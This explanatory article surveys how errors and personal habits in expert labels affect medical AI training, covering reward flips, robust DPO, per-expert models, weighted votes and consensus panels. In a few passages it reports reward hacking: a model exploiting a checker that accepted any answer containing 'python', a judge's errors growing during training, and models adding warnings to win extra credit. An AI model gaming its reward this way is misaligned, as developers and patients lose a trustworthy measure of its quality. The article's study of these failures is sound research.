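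Ye and colleagues had five copies of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recalculate the answers without access to the original labels, and generally kept a new label if at least four copies gave the same answer. They then trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on the same 4,593 cases with otherwise identical settings, rewarding one for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones.

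| Test | Trained on original labels | Trained on new labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 887 cases, scored against the new labels | 62.6% | 71.4% | 8.7 points |
| 50 cases, scored against physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% | 13.5 points |

The first version of the paper emphasised the 8.7 points, and the latest emphasises the 13.5. Each figure has a weakness. The 887-case test favours the model trained on the new labels, because Gemini produced both its training labels and nearly all the test labels. The physicians' answers avoid that problem, but the researchers chose those 50 cases from those where the old and new labels differed most, so the effect on an ordinary case is smaller.

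The 95% confidence interval for the 13.5 points (10.6 to 16.6) is also too narrow. It seems to reflect variation between training checkpoints, not the uncertainty from testing on only 50 cases. With that many cases, 13.5 points is about seven cases. Only one physician answered each case, so this test also relied on single-expert labels.

Unlike the original labels, the new ones also rewarded the model for declining to answer when the note lacked necessary information. Declining was the right response in 7.4% of the 887 cases, so much of the 8.7-point gap could come from learning when not to answer rather than from better calculation.

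On three related sets of medical questions, the model trained on the new labels was only about 1 point more accurate. The experiment still shows that errors in reward labels can affect a model even after training on thousands of cases. The errors were unlikely to cancel out because many were systematic, more like a doctor's fixed habit than random flips. For example, one faulty script double-counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness.

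### Training that tolerates random errors

Other studies have found that reinforcement learning can withstand a surprising number of wrong rewards. Most used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the language model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short Python programs and rewarded them for passing tests. In some runs, they reversed all the test results for a question with probability p. A reversal turns each push towards an answer into an equal push away from it, so the average push is (1 − 2p) times its original size, the same factor as in the preference formula. The average push still points in the right direction if p is below 50%.

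With unaltered rewards, their main model scored 0.890 on held-out problems. Its score stayed within 0.01 of that at reversal rates up to 20%. It was 0.014 lower at 25%, 0.020 lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. The differences up to 30% are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018.

The form of the error also mattered. When the researchers reversed results for individual answers or tests instead of whole questions, 10% noise lowered the best scores by 0.03 to 0.05. Such noise resembles the occasional mistakes of a physician who marks each answer separately.

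*Rate or Fate?* (2026) explains this tolerance with a number, J, which is 1 minus the sum of two error rates: the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and the share of right answers that it rejects. A checker that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has a J of 0.5. The theory predicts that errors mainly slow learning and don't change the model's final performance as long as J is positive. It also predicts that the model learns nothing if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative.

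In practice, slower learning often means a worse model, because developers stop training at some point. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that in the *Rate or Fate?* experiments, a model trained with a J of 0.3 scored 14.6 to 16.0, while one trained with correct rewards scored 20.8. The review also cites a mathematics study in which one model reached 72% accuracy with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with none flipped. Another model in that study collapsed with rewards flipped on 30% of the questions.

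These experiments understate the harm that errors in single-expert labels can do. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a question came up, so an answer that lost a reward on one pass could earn it on the next. A developer who stores one physician's diagnosis uses the same label on every pass, so training repeats any error in it.

### Errors that the model shares

A wrong reference diagnosis also affects rewards differently from flipping them at random. If none of the model's answers match the wrong diagnosis, they all get the same reward, so GRPO gets no training signal from the case. If the model sometimes makes the same mistake, training reinforces it.

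Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined an earlier study that had reported large gains from training on answers to mathematics problems that were all supposedly wrong. They found that at least 16% of those answers were right. They removed these and kept the rest, which were mistakes the same model had made before training.

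The mistakes lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the labels and by 9.8 points when they made up all of them, compared with training on correct answers. During training, the model earned far more reward from the wrong labels than from correct ones because it already tended to make these mistakes. A developer who judged progress by the reward would have thought the worse model was learning better.

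They also tested real human errors. They checked 600 questions that people had translated into database queries and corrected 372 of the translations. Models trained on the original translations were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. This is closer to the situation a developer faces with experts' labels, because people made the mistakes and the same wrong labels recurred throughout training. But 62% of the labels were wrong, which is about two to three times the estimated error rate for one physician.

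Gupta and Joshi conclude that the two sets of results mostly agree once the type of error is considered. Random flips harm training much less than wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes. A doctor's misdiagnosis is probably closer to the second type, because it is usually a plausible disease that a language model might also suggest. None of the experiments discussed here tested this with physicians' diagnoses.

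The worst results came from errors that the model could learn to exploit. In one experiment in the review, a checker marked any answer containing the word "python" as correct. The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker worked properly. A medical study in the review used a weak language model to mark answers against rubrics. Early in training, 39% of the criteria that it newly marked as met were not met, and this share later rose to 65%. An error rate measured before training can therefore underestimate the error rate at the end.

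The evidence on training is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Losses that correct for flips

If developers know how often labels are wrong, they can change the loss to compensate. One such method is robust DPO, which Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It calculates the chosen answer's lead, Δ, from how much training has changed the probability of each answer:

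$$\Delta = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(chosen)}{\pi_{start}(chosen)} - \log\frac{\pi(rejected)}{\pi_{start}(rejected)}\right]$$

Here π is the probability that the current model gives an answer, π_start is the probability before this training began, and β is a constant set by the developer. The ordinary loss is ℓ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ), as in a Bradley-Terry reward model. Robust DPO replaces it with

$$\ell_{robust} = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(\Delta) - e\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2e}$$

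The second term, ℓ(−Δ), is the loss if the label were reversed. If e is 0.18 and the truly better answer has a lead of 1, the ordinary loss without flips would be 0.31. The robust loss is 0.03 when the label is right and 1.59 when it is flipped. Since 82% of such labels are right and 18% are flipped, the average robust loss is 0.82 × 0.03 + 0.18 × 1.59, or 0.31. This matches the ordinary loss without flips, so on average the flips no longer shrink the lead.

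The correction works only on averages and cannot identify which labels are wrong. Dividing by 1 − 2e also magnifies random variation between labels, by a factor of 1.6 at 18% flips and 2.5 at 30%. With only one label per pair, a model that memorises its training data can become extremely confident in a wrong label, because the robust loss keeps falling steadily as the lead grows. The ordinary loss has this problem too, but it falls by less and less as the lead grows.

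Robust DPO also assumes that the developer knows e and that e is the same for every pair. Both assumptions are doubtful for medical labels. Wu estimates the existing error in HH-RLHF, a heavily studied dataset, at 10% to 15%, while Pan and colleagues' detector flagged 39%. Estimates for physicians' comparisons also vary widely.

Under the even-splits explanation, experts agree fully on 40% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, giving an overall error of 30%. A developer who sets e to 0.30 in effect converts each observed share into (observed share − 0.30)/0.40. This leaves an even split at 50%, so the correction doesn't change the borderline pairs, which contain all the errors. On the clear pairs, it turns 100% agreement into 175%, an impossible share that pushes the model towards unlimited confidence.

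Zhu and Kang tested a related correction for reinforcement learning. In their mathematics experiment, it did no better overall than ordinary training, even when given the true error rate. It also did not consistently improve results on the human errors in database queries. The method assumes that errors are unrelated to the question, but mistakes are more common on some questions than others.

Pan and colleagues make the same objection to uniform error rates in preference data, since ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. They instead drop the labels that conflict most with those of similar examples. This could remove careless mistakes, but also correct labels from experts who noticed something unusual about a case.

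Experts could also report how strong their preferences are. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe a loss that treats "significantly better" as a 95% preference and "negligibly better" as 65%. The best-fitting lead in reward is about 2.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so a physician's doubtful choices have less influence than confident ones. Afsharrad and colleagues call these percentages arbitrary and propose learning the boundaries between grades from the data. Both approaches need experts who can tell when a case is close, which the pathologists in the US breast study could partly do.

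## Experiments on learning one expert's habits

A model can become much more accurate than its teacher if the teacher's errors are random. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Who Said What* with images of handwritten digits. They changed each training label to a random wrong digit with a probability of 80%. A simple network trained on these labels misread only 8.23% of new images, compared with 1.01% for a network trained on correct labels. The correct label was still the most common one for images of each digit, because the errors were spread over nine other digits.

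If the teacher had always read one style of 7 as a 1, the network would have learned the mistake. An expert's habits mislead a model in the same way. For example, a model trained on labels from the doctor who refers every farmer for an angiogram would learn to do the same.

### Personal bias and chance

For answers of one kind, an expert's score can be written as

$$y = s + b_j + \varepsilon$$

Here s is the score that experts would give on average, b_j is the personal bias of expert j towards such answers, and ε is chance, which changes from one judgement to the next. If J experts share n answers equally and at random, with one label per answer, the variance of the error in their average score is

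$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n}$$

where σ_b and σ_ε are the standard deviations of the bias and of chance. More labels reduce only the second term. More experts reduce the first, even if no answer gets a second label.

Suppose the answers advise parents to watch a child's fever at home. Experts' biases towards this advice have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point. The table gives the typical error in the average score.

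| Labels | 1 expert | 10 experts | 40 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 4,000 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

Forty labels from 40 experts are slightly better than 4,000 labels from ten.

The same reasoning applies to comparisons if every annotator has their own reward function and each comparison goes to one annotator at random, as in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025).

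Dividing the labelling among several experts does not remove a bias that they all have. Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell (2023), in *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, consider such a bias nearly impossible to correct by training. They also changed the labels of children's chest X-rays to add false positives, false negatives or a mixture of both, and all three lowered a classifier's performance at about the same rate. This does not show that an expert's one-sided errors are no worse than random ones, because they chose the mislabelled images at random, so nothing in an image predicted the error. If a radiologist sees pneumonia in every blurred X-ray, a model can learn to make the same mistake.

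### Why training favours overrated answers

A reward model that has learned an expert's habits scores each answer as its quality plus the amount by which the expert overrates it. Suppose quality and overrating are unrelated and both follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 1 point and 0.6 points. Overrating then accounts for 0.36/1.36, or 26%, of any lead over the average score. An answer that scores 3 points above average is therefore typically 2.2 points better than average and 0.8 points overrated. If the reward model had learned the average habits of ten experts, the overrated part would be only 0.1 points.

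Overrating and underrating cancel out over all answers, but not over the high-scoring answers that training makes more likely. Training can also increase the overrating by changing what the language model writes. If an expert gives extra credit for each warning, the model can keep adding warnings after they have stopped helping the patient. Chance errors are harder to exploit because no feature of the answer predicts them.

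### Eleven intensive-care consultants

Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, tested how much a medical model depends on whose labels it learns from. Eleven consultants at a Glasgow hospital labelled the same 60 records of intensive-care patients by how ill the patient was, from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each record gave the patient's heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen, oxygen supply, and doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline.

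The researchers trained one classifier on each consultant's labels, then ran all 11 on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half came from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the hour before a patient died. Kappa between pairs of classifiers averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Other types of classifier gave similar results.

Some of the consultants' habits showed up in the grades their classifiers gave the Swiss patients. Consultant 2 had given grade E to 10% of the Glasgow records, and that consultant's classifier gave it to 11.2% of the Bern records. For consultant 8, the figures were under 2% and 1.5%. Both classifiers had reproduced their own consultant's labels well in Glasgow, which suggests that the two consultants applied different rules fairly consistently.

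However, chance probably explains part of the disagreement. With only 60 labels per consultant, a few careless grades can change a classifier, and no consultant labelled the records twice. Classifiers trained on thousands of labels each would probably agree more.

The researchers also counted grade A as a prediction that the patient would leave within the hour and grade E as a prediction of death. Kappa among all 11 classifiers was 0.174 for patients who left alive and 0.267 for those who died. The researchers suggest that experts agree more about mortality than about discharge, but caution that the training data contained few E grades. In addition, the consultants had graded how ill the patients were and had not been asked to predict either event.

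### The majority vote in intensive care

A classifier trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants got 25.4% of the Bern records right. The figure rose to 43.8% when the vote included only the consultants whose labels were most "learnable", meaning that a classifier could reproduce them well on held-out Glasgow records. The researchers conclude that developers should check how learnable each expert's labels are before combining them.

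The scoring may explain much of the improvement. Only grades A and E could be correct, so a classifier that mostly gave middle grades scored badly even if it ranked the patients sensibly. The classifiers trained on the labels of Consultants 2 and 4, which were among the easiest to learn, also recognised the most discharges.

In a second test, the researchers averaged predictions over five hours for each patient. In one version, they treated an average of 3 or less (grade C or milder) as a prediction of discharge and 4 or more as a prediction of death. The selected consultants' advantage almost disappeared. Across the 11 classifiers, the correlation between learnability and performance in Bern was −0.51, compared with 0.51 in the original test. More learnable labels therefore did not reliably produce better classifiers. An expert can also apply a bad rule consistently, like the radiology resident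 who gave the same readings of spinal fractures each time but missed most of the cancers.

### Six pathologists

An experiment on prostate cancer more clearly separates each pathologist's habits from the standard they share. For *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Evaluate Performance of a Classifier*, Nir, Karimi and colleagues (2019) had six pathologists mark benign tissue and three grades of cancer in samples from 231 patients. They trained a separate network on each pathologist's labels and one more on the majority vote, then compared every network with every pathologist on held-out patients. The table gives the weighted kappas. The middle column averages the results of the five networks trained on colleagues' labels.

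| Compared with | Network trained on own labels | Networks trained on colleagues' labels | Network trained on majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist 1 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Pathologist 2 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Pathologist 3 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Pathologist 4 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Pathologist 5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Pathologist 6 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.59 |

Networks agreed with a pathologist more when trained on that pathologist's own labels (average kappa 0.57) than when trained on a colleague's (0.48), which suggests that they learned personal habits. Yet the network trained on majority-vote labels agreed with four of the six pathologists better than the networks trained on their own labels did. For these four, the benefit of fewer label errors outweighed the loss of information about the pathologist's habits. The test somewhat favours the majority vote, because each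 pathologist's own labels contributed to it.

An expert's habits seem to matter more when a task leaves more room for judgement. *Uncertainty-aware automatic TNM staging classification for [18F] Fluorodeoxyglucose PET-CT reports* describes a model trained on one annotator's labels of lung cancer reports. The model's kappa on whether a report expressed uncertainty was 0.56 with that annotator and 0.46 with another. Its kappa on whether the cancer had spread to distant organs was 0.81 with the first annotator and 0.75 with the second. The model agreed with both annotators about equally on the tumour itself and the lymph nodes.

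### PrecepTron

Buckley and colleagues needed only 2 to 46 medical cases per task to train PrecepTron, a judge model, on physicians' scores. They started with Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and trained a small set of additional weights for each rubric. Each case had many answers. The two landmark diagnostic cases used for training, for example, supplied 93 scored answers.

| Task | Training cases | Agreement before training | Agreement after training | Agreement between physicians |
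|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult published cases | 20% of cases | 82% | 92% | 92% |
| Emergency patients | 20% of cases | 87% | 91% | 88% |
| Consultation notes | 20% of cases | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 2 | 46% | 61% | 67% |
| Managing patients | 2 | 72% | 80% | 95% |

PrecepTron matched the physicians on the three tasks with more training cases. It improved on the other two tasks, which had only two training cases each, but still fell short of the physicians. The comparison favours PrecepTron even where it matched them, because the researchers compared its scores with a score that physicians had reconciled or averaged, but compared physicians directly with each other. A reconciled or averaged score contains less chance error than one physician's score. For emergency patients, weighted kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60 during training, although percent agreement rose.

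Written instructions were a poor substitute for training on scores. With only the published rubric, GPT-5 agreed with physicians on 30% of answers to the landmark cases and gave an average of 59% of the points, while the physicians gave 74%. Adding five scored examples to Qwen3-32B's instructions did not consistently help, and on consultation notes it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%. The scores evidently contain information missing from the rubric about how the physicians applied it.

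Buckley and colleagues consider this useful because a judge trained on one panel can score new models by the same standard as old ones, without a new panel's preferences affecting the comparison. Researchers could also replace generalists' preferences with specialists', or adapt a national test to local practice by having local physicians score a small set of answers. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that PrecepTron inherits each panel's biases, so although it reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies, this does not show that the original physicians scored the answers correctly.

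Learning this quickly is also a risk for a developer who wants a reward model. If 93 scores can noticeably change how a model applies a rubric, the model can also learn a physician's leniency about vague diagnoses from them. The training method can amplify such habits. To stop PrecepTron from giving nearly every answer a common score, the researchers repeated examples from rarer score ranges up to five times, so one physician's unusual low score could count five times. When physicians had scored an answer differently and had not reconciled their scores, the researchers trained on one of the scores at random.

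The study does not show how much of the improvement came from habits and how much from a standard most physicians share. Testing PrecepTron against a second panel, as Nir and colleagues tested each network against other pathologists, would help separate the two.

A search for high scores can find overrated answers, as one published example shows. Buckley and colleagues looked for cases that GPT-5 could solve from very little text. PrecepTron gave the top diagnostic score to GPT-5's answer about a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and fatigue. The answer listed three explanations involving an abnormal heart rhythm. She actually had a hole between her oesophagus and the sac around her heart, caused by an earlier procedure to treat the rhythm. A top score requires the correct diagnosis, which GPT-5 had not listed. Buckley and colleagues call the score borderline and suggest that PrecepTron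 may have learned to score leniently from the physicians. If the score were used as a reward, training would make similar answers more common.

### Separate models of each doctor

If developers record who made each label, they can try to model each expert's habits instead of averaging over them. In the main experiment of *Who Said What*, Guan and colleagues used 126,522 photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors had graded for diabetic damage on a five-point scale. Two doctors grading the same image agreed 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded an image again gave the same grade 70.7% of the time.

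Their network had a shared part that analysed the image, followed by 31 separate outputs. Thirty outputs each predicted the grades of one doctor who had labelled at least 1,000 images, and the last predicted the grades of all the other doctors. Each label trained only the output for the doctor who made it. The network could therefore model a severe grade as partly the result of a strict doctor, whereas a network trained on average grades would have to model it as a result of the image.

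For each new image, the researchers averaged the 31 predictions. They tested this method on 3,547 images that three retina specialists had graded and discussed until they agreed. Averaging the predictions gave an error rate of 21.86%, compared with 23.83% for a network trained on average grades. Giving some doctors more weight lowered the error rate to 20.58%, but letting the weights vary from image to image did not lower it further.

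The researchers learned these weights by using some doctors' outputs to predict other doctors' grades. This reduces the influence of unreliable doctors, but it could also reduce that of a doctor who is right when most colleagues are wrong.

More recently, researchers have often tried to reproduce each expert's style instead of removing it. *ProSona* (2025) uses written descriptions of annotators to produce outlines of organs or tumours in a particular expert's style. *Probabilistic Modeling of Multi-rater Medical Image Segmentation for Diversity and Personalization* (2025) models the experts, their outlines and the images together. These methods can give a surgeon several plausible outlines of a tumour, but a developer who needs one reward still has to decide how to combine the outlines.

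*LoRe* (2025) applies a similar idea to reward models for chatbot users in general. It learns a few basic reward functions that everyone shares and gives each person a set of weights:

$$R_j(x) = w_{j1}v_1(x) + w_{j2}v_2(x) + \dots + w_{jK}v_K(x)$$

Suppose answer A scores 2 on the first function and 0 on the second, and answer B scores the reverse. A physician with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives A a reward of 1.6 and B a reward of 0.4. A colleague with the opposite weights prefers B. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) explains that once the shared functions are fixed, the model needs to learn only K weights for a new annotator, which takes very few comparisons. The model can therefore represent many physicians with little data from each, or copy a single physician just as easily.

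Other methods assume that there is one correct ranking and that annotators differ in how reliably they report it. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes an early example, Crowd-BT, as a mixture of the ordinary Bradley-Terry model and a reversed one:

$$P_j(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \eta_j\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1-\eta_j)\,\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

An η_j of 0.82 is equivalent to flipping 18% of annotator j's choices at random. The method suits careless workers better than experts with different principles. A psychiatrist who consistently marks down answers without an AI disclaimer could look unreliable only because colleagues don't. Newer models described in the same paper include terms for systematic bias, so they fit such a psychiatrist better.

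None of these methods can correct for the habits of a single expert who labels the whole dataset, because they all need other experts' labels for comparison.

### The size of physicians' habits

These habits seem to differ in size between two of the studies of chatbot answers. In HealthBench, differences in physicians' overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in yes-or-no judgements. In Jafari and colleagues' study, two psychiatrists' average scores on one five-point scale differed by 1.69 points.

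The figures measure different things. The 2.4% share is small, but Borgohain and Mariathas report a variance of 0.0043 for it, or a standard deviation of 0.066. The typical physician's pass rate is therefore about 7 percentage points above or below the average of 77%. Among three physicians picked at random, the strictest and the most lenient would typically be about 11 points apart. The psychiatrists' averages over all eight scales ranged from 3.64 to 4.19, a gap equal to 14% of the distance from 1 to 5. By this rough comparison, overall strictness varied about as much among the physicians as among the psychiatrists.

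The 1.69-point gap on the scale for the AI's limits is 42% of the distance from 1 to 5. The gap was 31% for empathy and 10% to 18% for the other six scales. The closest equivalent in HealthBench is a physician's personal reading of a particular criterion, which accounted for roughly 8% of the variation. Together with the physician's overall strictness, it puts the typical physician's pass rate on any one criterion about 14 percentage points from the average. The pass rates of three physicians would typically span about 23 percentage points, which is within the range of the psychiatrists' gaps.

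Using one physician can still be risky, even though HealthBench's physician effect is small. If one physician labelled the whole dataset, that physician's habits would shift the pass rate on a typical criterion by about 14 points, however many answers they judged. If all 186 physicians shared the work equally, this error would be about 1 point.

Pass rates and averages also don't show some habits. The correlation between ratings for empathy and for the AI's limits was 0.90 for psychiatrist B and 0.05 for psychiatrist C. A reward model trained on B's ratings would learn to treat the two almost as one quality, while one trained on C's would learn to treat them as unrelated. Adjusting both psychiatrists' scores to the same average would not remove this difference.

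## Votes, consensus reads and adjudication panels

A developer who pays several experts to judge each case has to combine their opinions into one label. The simplest way is a majority vote among experts who judge separately. In a consensus read, the experts discuss the case and agree on a label. In adjudication, another expert or a structured discussion settles only the cases on which the first experts disagree.

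### Independent votes

Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions*, used the 6,900 diagnoses from the US breast study to estimate the effect of second opinions. For every possible group of three pathologists who had read the same slide, they took the diagnosis that at least two had chosen, or the one of middle severity if all three differed. This gives the same result as asking two pathologists and calling in a third only when the first two disagree.

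A single pathologist's diagnosis was wrong 24.7% of the time and the group's diagnosis 18.1%, measured against the three-expert consensus. Two pathologists disagreed on about 30% of the slides, so the procedure needs an average of 2.3 readings per slide. If all slides had been equally hard and had only two possible diagnoses, voting would have cut the error rate to about 15%. Pathologists who saw at least ten breast biopsies a week were wrong less often, 21.5% of the time alone and 14.3% in groups made up only of such pathologists.

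Voting helped least on atypia slides, where single labels were least reliable. Pathologists reading alone misclassified 52.2% of these slides, and the rate stayed above 34% under every strategy, even though more than half of the slides needed a third reader. When most pathologists would misread a slide, extra votes make the wrong label more likely.

Elmore and colleagues also tested getting second opinions on only some slides. Limiting them to diagnoses of invasive cancer, for which many US laboratories require a second opinion, hardly reduced the overall error rate (23.9%), because pathologists already agree on those diagnoses. Getting a second opinion whenever the pathologist wanted one or the laboratory required one reduced the rate to 19.2%, nearly as low as with second opinions on every slide. Second opinions also reduced errors on slides that the first pathologist had considered easy.

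The gains are larger when doctors can name any disease. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, studied 1,572 teaching cases that doctors and medical students had solved online. Each person ranked possible diagnoses. The researchers gave the first diagnosis 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, then added up each diagnosis's points across the group.

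Suppose three doctors consider the man with the tight chest. One lists a heart attack and then a blood clot in the lung, another lists the same two in reverse order, and the third lists a torn aorta and then a clot. If a diagnosis gets 1 point for each first place and half a point for each second place, the clot gets 2 points, the heart attack 1.5 and the torn aorta 1. The clot therefore comes first, although only one doctor ranked it first.

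The correct diagnosis was among the top three for 62.5% of individuals, about 75% of groups of two and 85.6% of groups of nine. Groups of two non-specialists (77.7%) also did better than single specialists working in their own field (66.3%). Pooling probably works well here because wrong guesses are scattered over many diseases. Pathologists choosing among four categories, by contrast, tend to make the same wrong choice.

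The study's reference standard relied on single experts. A diagnosis counted as correct if it matched the one the case's author had intended, and one researcher judged all the matches. In a trial run, two of the researchers had judged matches with an agreement of kappa 0.70. Pooling has also helped in other settings. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) report a benefit for family doctors in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*. *External quality assessment (EQA) program for the immunohistochemical detection* reports that second opinions raised Chinese laboratories' agreement with reference scores for breast cancer stains from 80.9% to 90.9%.

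A vote can also make labels look more reliable than they are. In *Med-RewardBench*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had three general practitioners choose the better of two answers and reported that at least two of them agreed on every answer checked. This agreement was guaranteed, because when three people choose between two options and ties aren't allowed, at least two must make the same choice.

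### Weighted votes

A majority vote counts every expert equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each expert's error rates without knowing the right answers, which makes it possible to give better experts more weight. According to Toloka's software documentation page *DawidSkene*, the method alternates between estimating the experts' error rates from the current best guess at the right answers and using those rates to improve the guess.

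Suppose doctors A, B and C each mark the same 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. They all agree on 47 answers. A is outvoted on 11, B on 21 and C on 21. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that half the answers are safe and that each doctor makes both kinds of mistake equally often. The full method estimates each doctor's two error rates separately.

1. Treat the majority vote as correct. A is then right on 89% of the answers, and B and C on 79% each.
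2. Use these accuracies to reconsider each answer. Where A was outvoted, the odds in her favour are 0.89/0.11, or 8.1. The odds for B and C are 3.8 each, which multiply to 14.2. A's chance of being right is 8.1/(8.1 + 14.2), or 36%.
3. Recalculate the accuracies. Each of these 11 answers now counts as 36% correct for A and 64% correct for B and C, and the other answers get similar fractions.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

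| Round | A's accuracy | B's and C's accuracy | Chance that A is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 79% | 36% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| 4 | 89% | 73% | 53% |
| Final | 95% | 70% | 78% |

In the weighted vote, A's label overrides those of B and C together, because A agrees with each of them on 68 answers, while B and C agree with each other on only 58. If the assumptions hold, the weighted vote is wrong on 5% of the answers, compared with 11% for the majority vote.

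The most important assumption is that the doctors make their mistakes independently. Suppose that A is right 90% of the time, and that B and C are right 80% of the time but make exactly the same mistakes, perhaps because they trained together. B and C then agree on every answer, and A agrees with them on 74%. The method would estimate that B and C are never wrong and that A is right only 74% of the time, so A, the best doctor, would lose her influence.

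Experts' mistakes are also related when some cases are harder than others, as they are in medicine. With three doctors and yes-or-no labels, the votes aren't enough to detect this. The full method has seven unknowns (the share of safe answers and two error rates per doctor), and the votes provide exactly seven independent frequencies, so the method can usually fit them perfectly even when the doctors' mistakes are related.

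### Discussion

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared majority votes with discussion on 1,958 photographs of the back of the eye. Three retina specialists graded each photograph separately for diabetic damage, then discussed any they disagreed on until they reached consensus. Individually, the specialists recognised 74.4% to 82.1% of the images that the final grades classed as showing moderate or worse damage. Their majority vote recognised 88.1%, and the group recognised the remaining 11.9% only after discussion.

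Discussion gets a perfect score in this comparison by definition, because its result is the reference standard. The reasons other graders disagreed with that result are better evidence that discussion helped. The majority vote of three general ophthalmologists differed from the specialists' final grade on 193 photographs. In 36% of these, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. In another 20%, the cause was an artefact, such as a speck of dust on the lens that looked like disease. Once one specialist points out a possible microaneurysm or artefact, the others can check it.

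The specialists also discovered that they had been using different rules. Some had looked for signs of swelling over a wider area of the retina than the protocol specified. The boundaries between grades were vague, and many disagreements disappeared once the three agreed on more precise definitions. They said afterwards that these definitions were stricter than those used in everyday practice.

The discussed grades also made it easier to tell which model was better. When the researchers trained models on sharper images, the area under the curve (where 1 is perfect) for detecting mild or worse damage rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the discussed grades, but by only about 1% against the majority vote. A small microaneurysm might fill one pixel in the old images and about seven in the new ones. The majority vote had missed many of these spots, so a model that learned to detect them probably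 scored little higher against it.

Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, studied why some disagreements persist after discussion. Thirty-six experts adjudicated which of five sleep stages applied to each of 4,543 segments of sleep recordings. The experts' backgrounds, the quality and display of the data, and the classification guidelines all affected how often experts disagreed at first and how often discussion resolved the disagreement. Discussion also significantly changed measurements that doctors use to choose treatments.

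In an early session, three sleep technologists sometimes agreed as soon as someone changed the display settings. Schaekermann and colleagues also cite a distinction between disagreements caused by missing information and those caused by different organising principles. Discussion can supply missing information, but it is less likely to change the principles of psychiatrists A and C, who disagreed about whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI.

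A record of the discussion can be useful beyond the case itself. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), ten non-specialist eye professionals understood the reasons for correct diagnoses better when they could read the specialists' discussions than when they saw only which of their own labels were wrong.

### Deference and shared habits

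When experts discuss a case, one member can sway the others, which can't happen when they vote independently. In the technologists' meeting, the group sometimes favoured the most dominant member or the one who seemed most expert. Schaekermann and colleagues therefore moved the discussion online and hid the experts' identities and backgrounds. Without such precautions, a consensus read by three doctors can reflect little more than the senior doctor's opinion.

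Some procedures openly give one senior doctor the decision. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two annotators answered questions about patients with a blood cancer, and when they disagreed, one senior haematologist's answer became the reference standard. The hardest questions therefore still have single-expert labels.

A panel cannot remove a habit that all its members share. 健闻咨询's *训练大模型的医生干不动了* (2026), a Chinese article based on interviews with three doctors who had worked on medical AI, gives an example. One of the doctors had rated the answers of an internet company's health assistant. Two raters scored each conversation separately and then agreed on a score, which a team leader checked, and the company encouraged the raters to argue.

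The raters also had an unwritten rule against giving full marks too readily. If they gave full marks too often, the leader sent the work back, so they looked for faults even in very good answers. Because the raters and the leader all followed the rule, a high agreement rate would not have revealed it. A reward model trained on such scores would have trouble distinguishing excellent answers from good ones, and might learn to penalise whatever faults are easiest to find.

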